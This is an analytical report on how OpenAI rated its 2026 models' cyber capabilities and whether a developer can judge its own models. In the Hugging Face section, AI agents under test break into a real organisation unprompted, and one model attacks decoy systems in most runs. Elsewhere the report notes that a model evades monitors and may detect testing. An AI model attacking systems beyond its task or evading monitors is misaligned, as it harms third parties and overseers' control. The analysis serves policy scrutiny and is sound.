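Later that month, OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were both Critical, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In September, OpenAI had treated the cheaper model's previous version, GPT-6 Sol, as High. OpenAI therefore went from classifying its flagship as Critical to classifying a cheaper model the same way within about two months.

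The table sets out how OpenAI used past attacks in each decision.

| Decision in 2026 | Standard of proof | Evidence for the rating | Use of past attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High (February) | Could not rule it out | Passed three tests | Unnamed incidents guided the choice of tests; ATT&CK scenarios tested refusals |
| Astra possibly Critical (7 August) | Could not rule it out | Early tests and expert assessments | None cited |
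| Astra rated Critical (1 September) | Believed that it met the definition | Benchmarks, attacks on two real products, Irregular's tests | Real conversations tested the monitor; the Hugging Face break-in changed the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Cyber rated Critical (November) | Stated as a finding | Large numbers of new flaws and exploits | Rising misuse mentioned at launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol rated Critical (November) | Stated as a finding | OpenAI's evaluations | None in the summary that Mowshowitz quotes |

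Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a restricted release in 2026. A year earlier, its framework had no formal cyber threshold. A developer that restricts a model on general grounds can act quickly, but outsiders have no definition to check the decision against. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to prepare for a capability level without declaring that a model has reached it, whereas OpenAI's precautionary approach gives the same label to models that may have reached a level and models confirmed to have reached it.

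### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most informative attack of 2026 for judging a model's capability was carried out by AI agents, with no human attacker. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known flaws into working exploits. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that OpenAI had not released.

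This event avoids several weaknesses of misuse reports. OpenAI ran the agents and had full logs, and the target was a real organisation. No criminal directed the attack, so the results don't mix a criminal's skill with the models'. But two models took part, so it is unclear what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI reported in the system card that the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but in testing could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The Hugging Face attack appears to challenge that finding, depending on how one reads the definition of Critical.

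#### Does the event meet the definition?

One break-in cannot meet the zero-day condition, which requires exploits for many hardened critical systems. The other condition concerns novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets by a model given a high-level goal.

The agents fit the threshold's description of goals at least as well as a model in a cyber range does. OpenAI had given them exploit-writing exercises and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, so they chose the target and made the plan themselves, then carried it out and achieved a real compromise.

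It is less clear whether the target was hardened, since even a technology company's defences may fall short of current good practice. It is also unclear whether the attack was novel, because an unexpected attack can still use familiar techniques.

The event is therefore stronger evidence than any misuse case that the two models together warrant a Critical rating, but it is not conclusive. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol alone, because the prototype may have done the hardest parts. UK AISI later found that Sol never solved Zero Energy, which fits OpenAI's High rating but does not prove it. Investigators could learn more by testing Sol alone on the same task, against a copy of the systems the agents attacked.

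#### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not change Sol's rating. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed the model "at the High (rather than Critical) threshold" and added that Astra had not been involved in the attack. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not compare the attack with the definition of Critical or rate the prototype. The missing rating matters even though OpenAI had not released the prototype, because its framework requires safeguards during development for any Critical model.

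OpenAI instead treated the event as a failure of safeguards and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends). It said it believed, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but it addresses risk and doesn't establish what the models can do without those safeguards.

OpenAI paused much of its research that involved running code, isolated its test environments more strictly, and extended monitoring to more of its training. It also paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

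In February, OpenAI decided that a model with High cyber capability needs internal safeguards only if it can also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI could not yet measure well. The July break-in shows the weakness of that position, since a developer that cannot measure this ability may not know when safeguards are required. It is unclear whether requiring them for every High cyber model would have prevented the attack, because the disputed wording concerns internal use and the agents were in a test.

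OpenAI also built a new test from the event. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoys nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the model may sometimes detect that it is being tested. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

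### Can a company rate its own models?

OpenAI chooses the tests, interprets the results, judges the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. It also earns money from the release. Critics had complained before the 2026 decisions that its definitions were vague. OpenAI gives numerical pass marks for the biology tests in the Astra card, such as 54% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but none for the cyber benchmarks, so a reader cannot tell what score would have left Astra at High.

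The tests also change from one decision to the next. By September OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests behind the February decision, because models had become too good at them. Replacing such tests is reasonable, but outsiders then can't compare models across levels on a single scale. OpenAI could help by running a few older models on each new test, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

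Mowshowitz, who criticised the 2023 framework while blogging as thezvi, is less worried about GPT-6.2 Astra's Critical rating than about its consequences. OpenAI reported that the model resisted jailbreaks less well before the company adjusted its refusals, and that it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that reading a model's reasoning already has little value in the cases that matter, or soon will. If he is right, OpenAI is relying on a safeguard for its most dangerous models that weakens as they improve. He accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts when they also see the model's actions, and he credits OpenAI with reporting the problems openly.

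OpenAI responds to criticism by pointing to its disclosure, caution and outside testing. It published the February rating of High without proof that the model had reached that level, and announced its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them. It says that the tighter controls on its research came at "great cost", which is some evidence that it doesn't use alarming ratings only as advertising. A Critical rating can still help OpenAI sell security products such as GPT-6 Cyber.

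Outside tests have partly confirmed the ratings. When CAISI, the American testing body, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new flaws in real software, the model made progress after tens of hours of work, which supports OpenAI's caution in February. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. UK AISI's Zero Energy results gave the most direct support for the Critical rating in November, two months after OpenAI had assigned it and released the model.

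These testers agree that Astra is far more capable than earlier models, but they have not confirmed that it meets every part of the definition. UK AISI's result comes from a single network with no security team. Astra's failures on fully hardened products in Irregular's tests suggest that it does not meet the zero-day condition, if that condition is read broadly. To test the condition properly, an outside body would have to try the model on many critical systems, with permission from the companies that make or run them.
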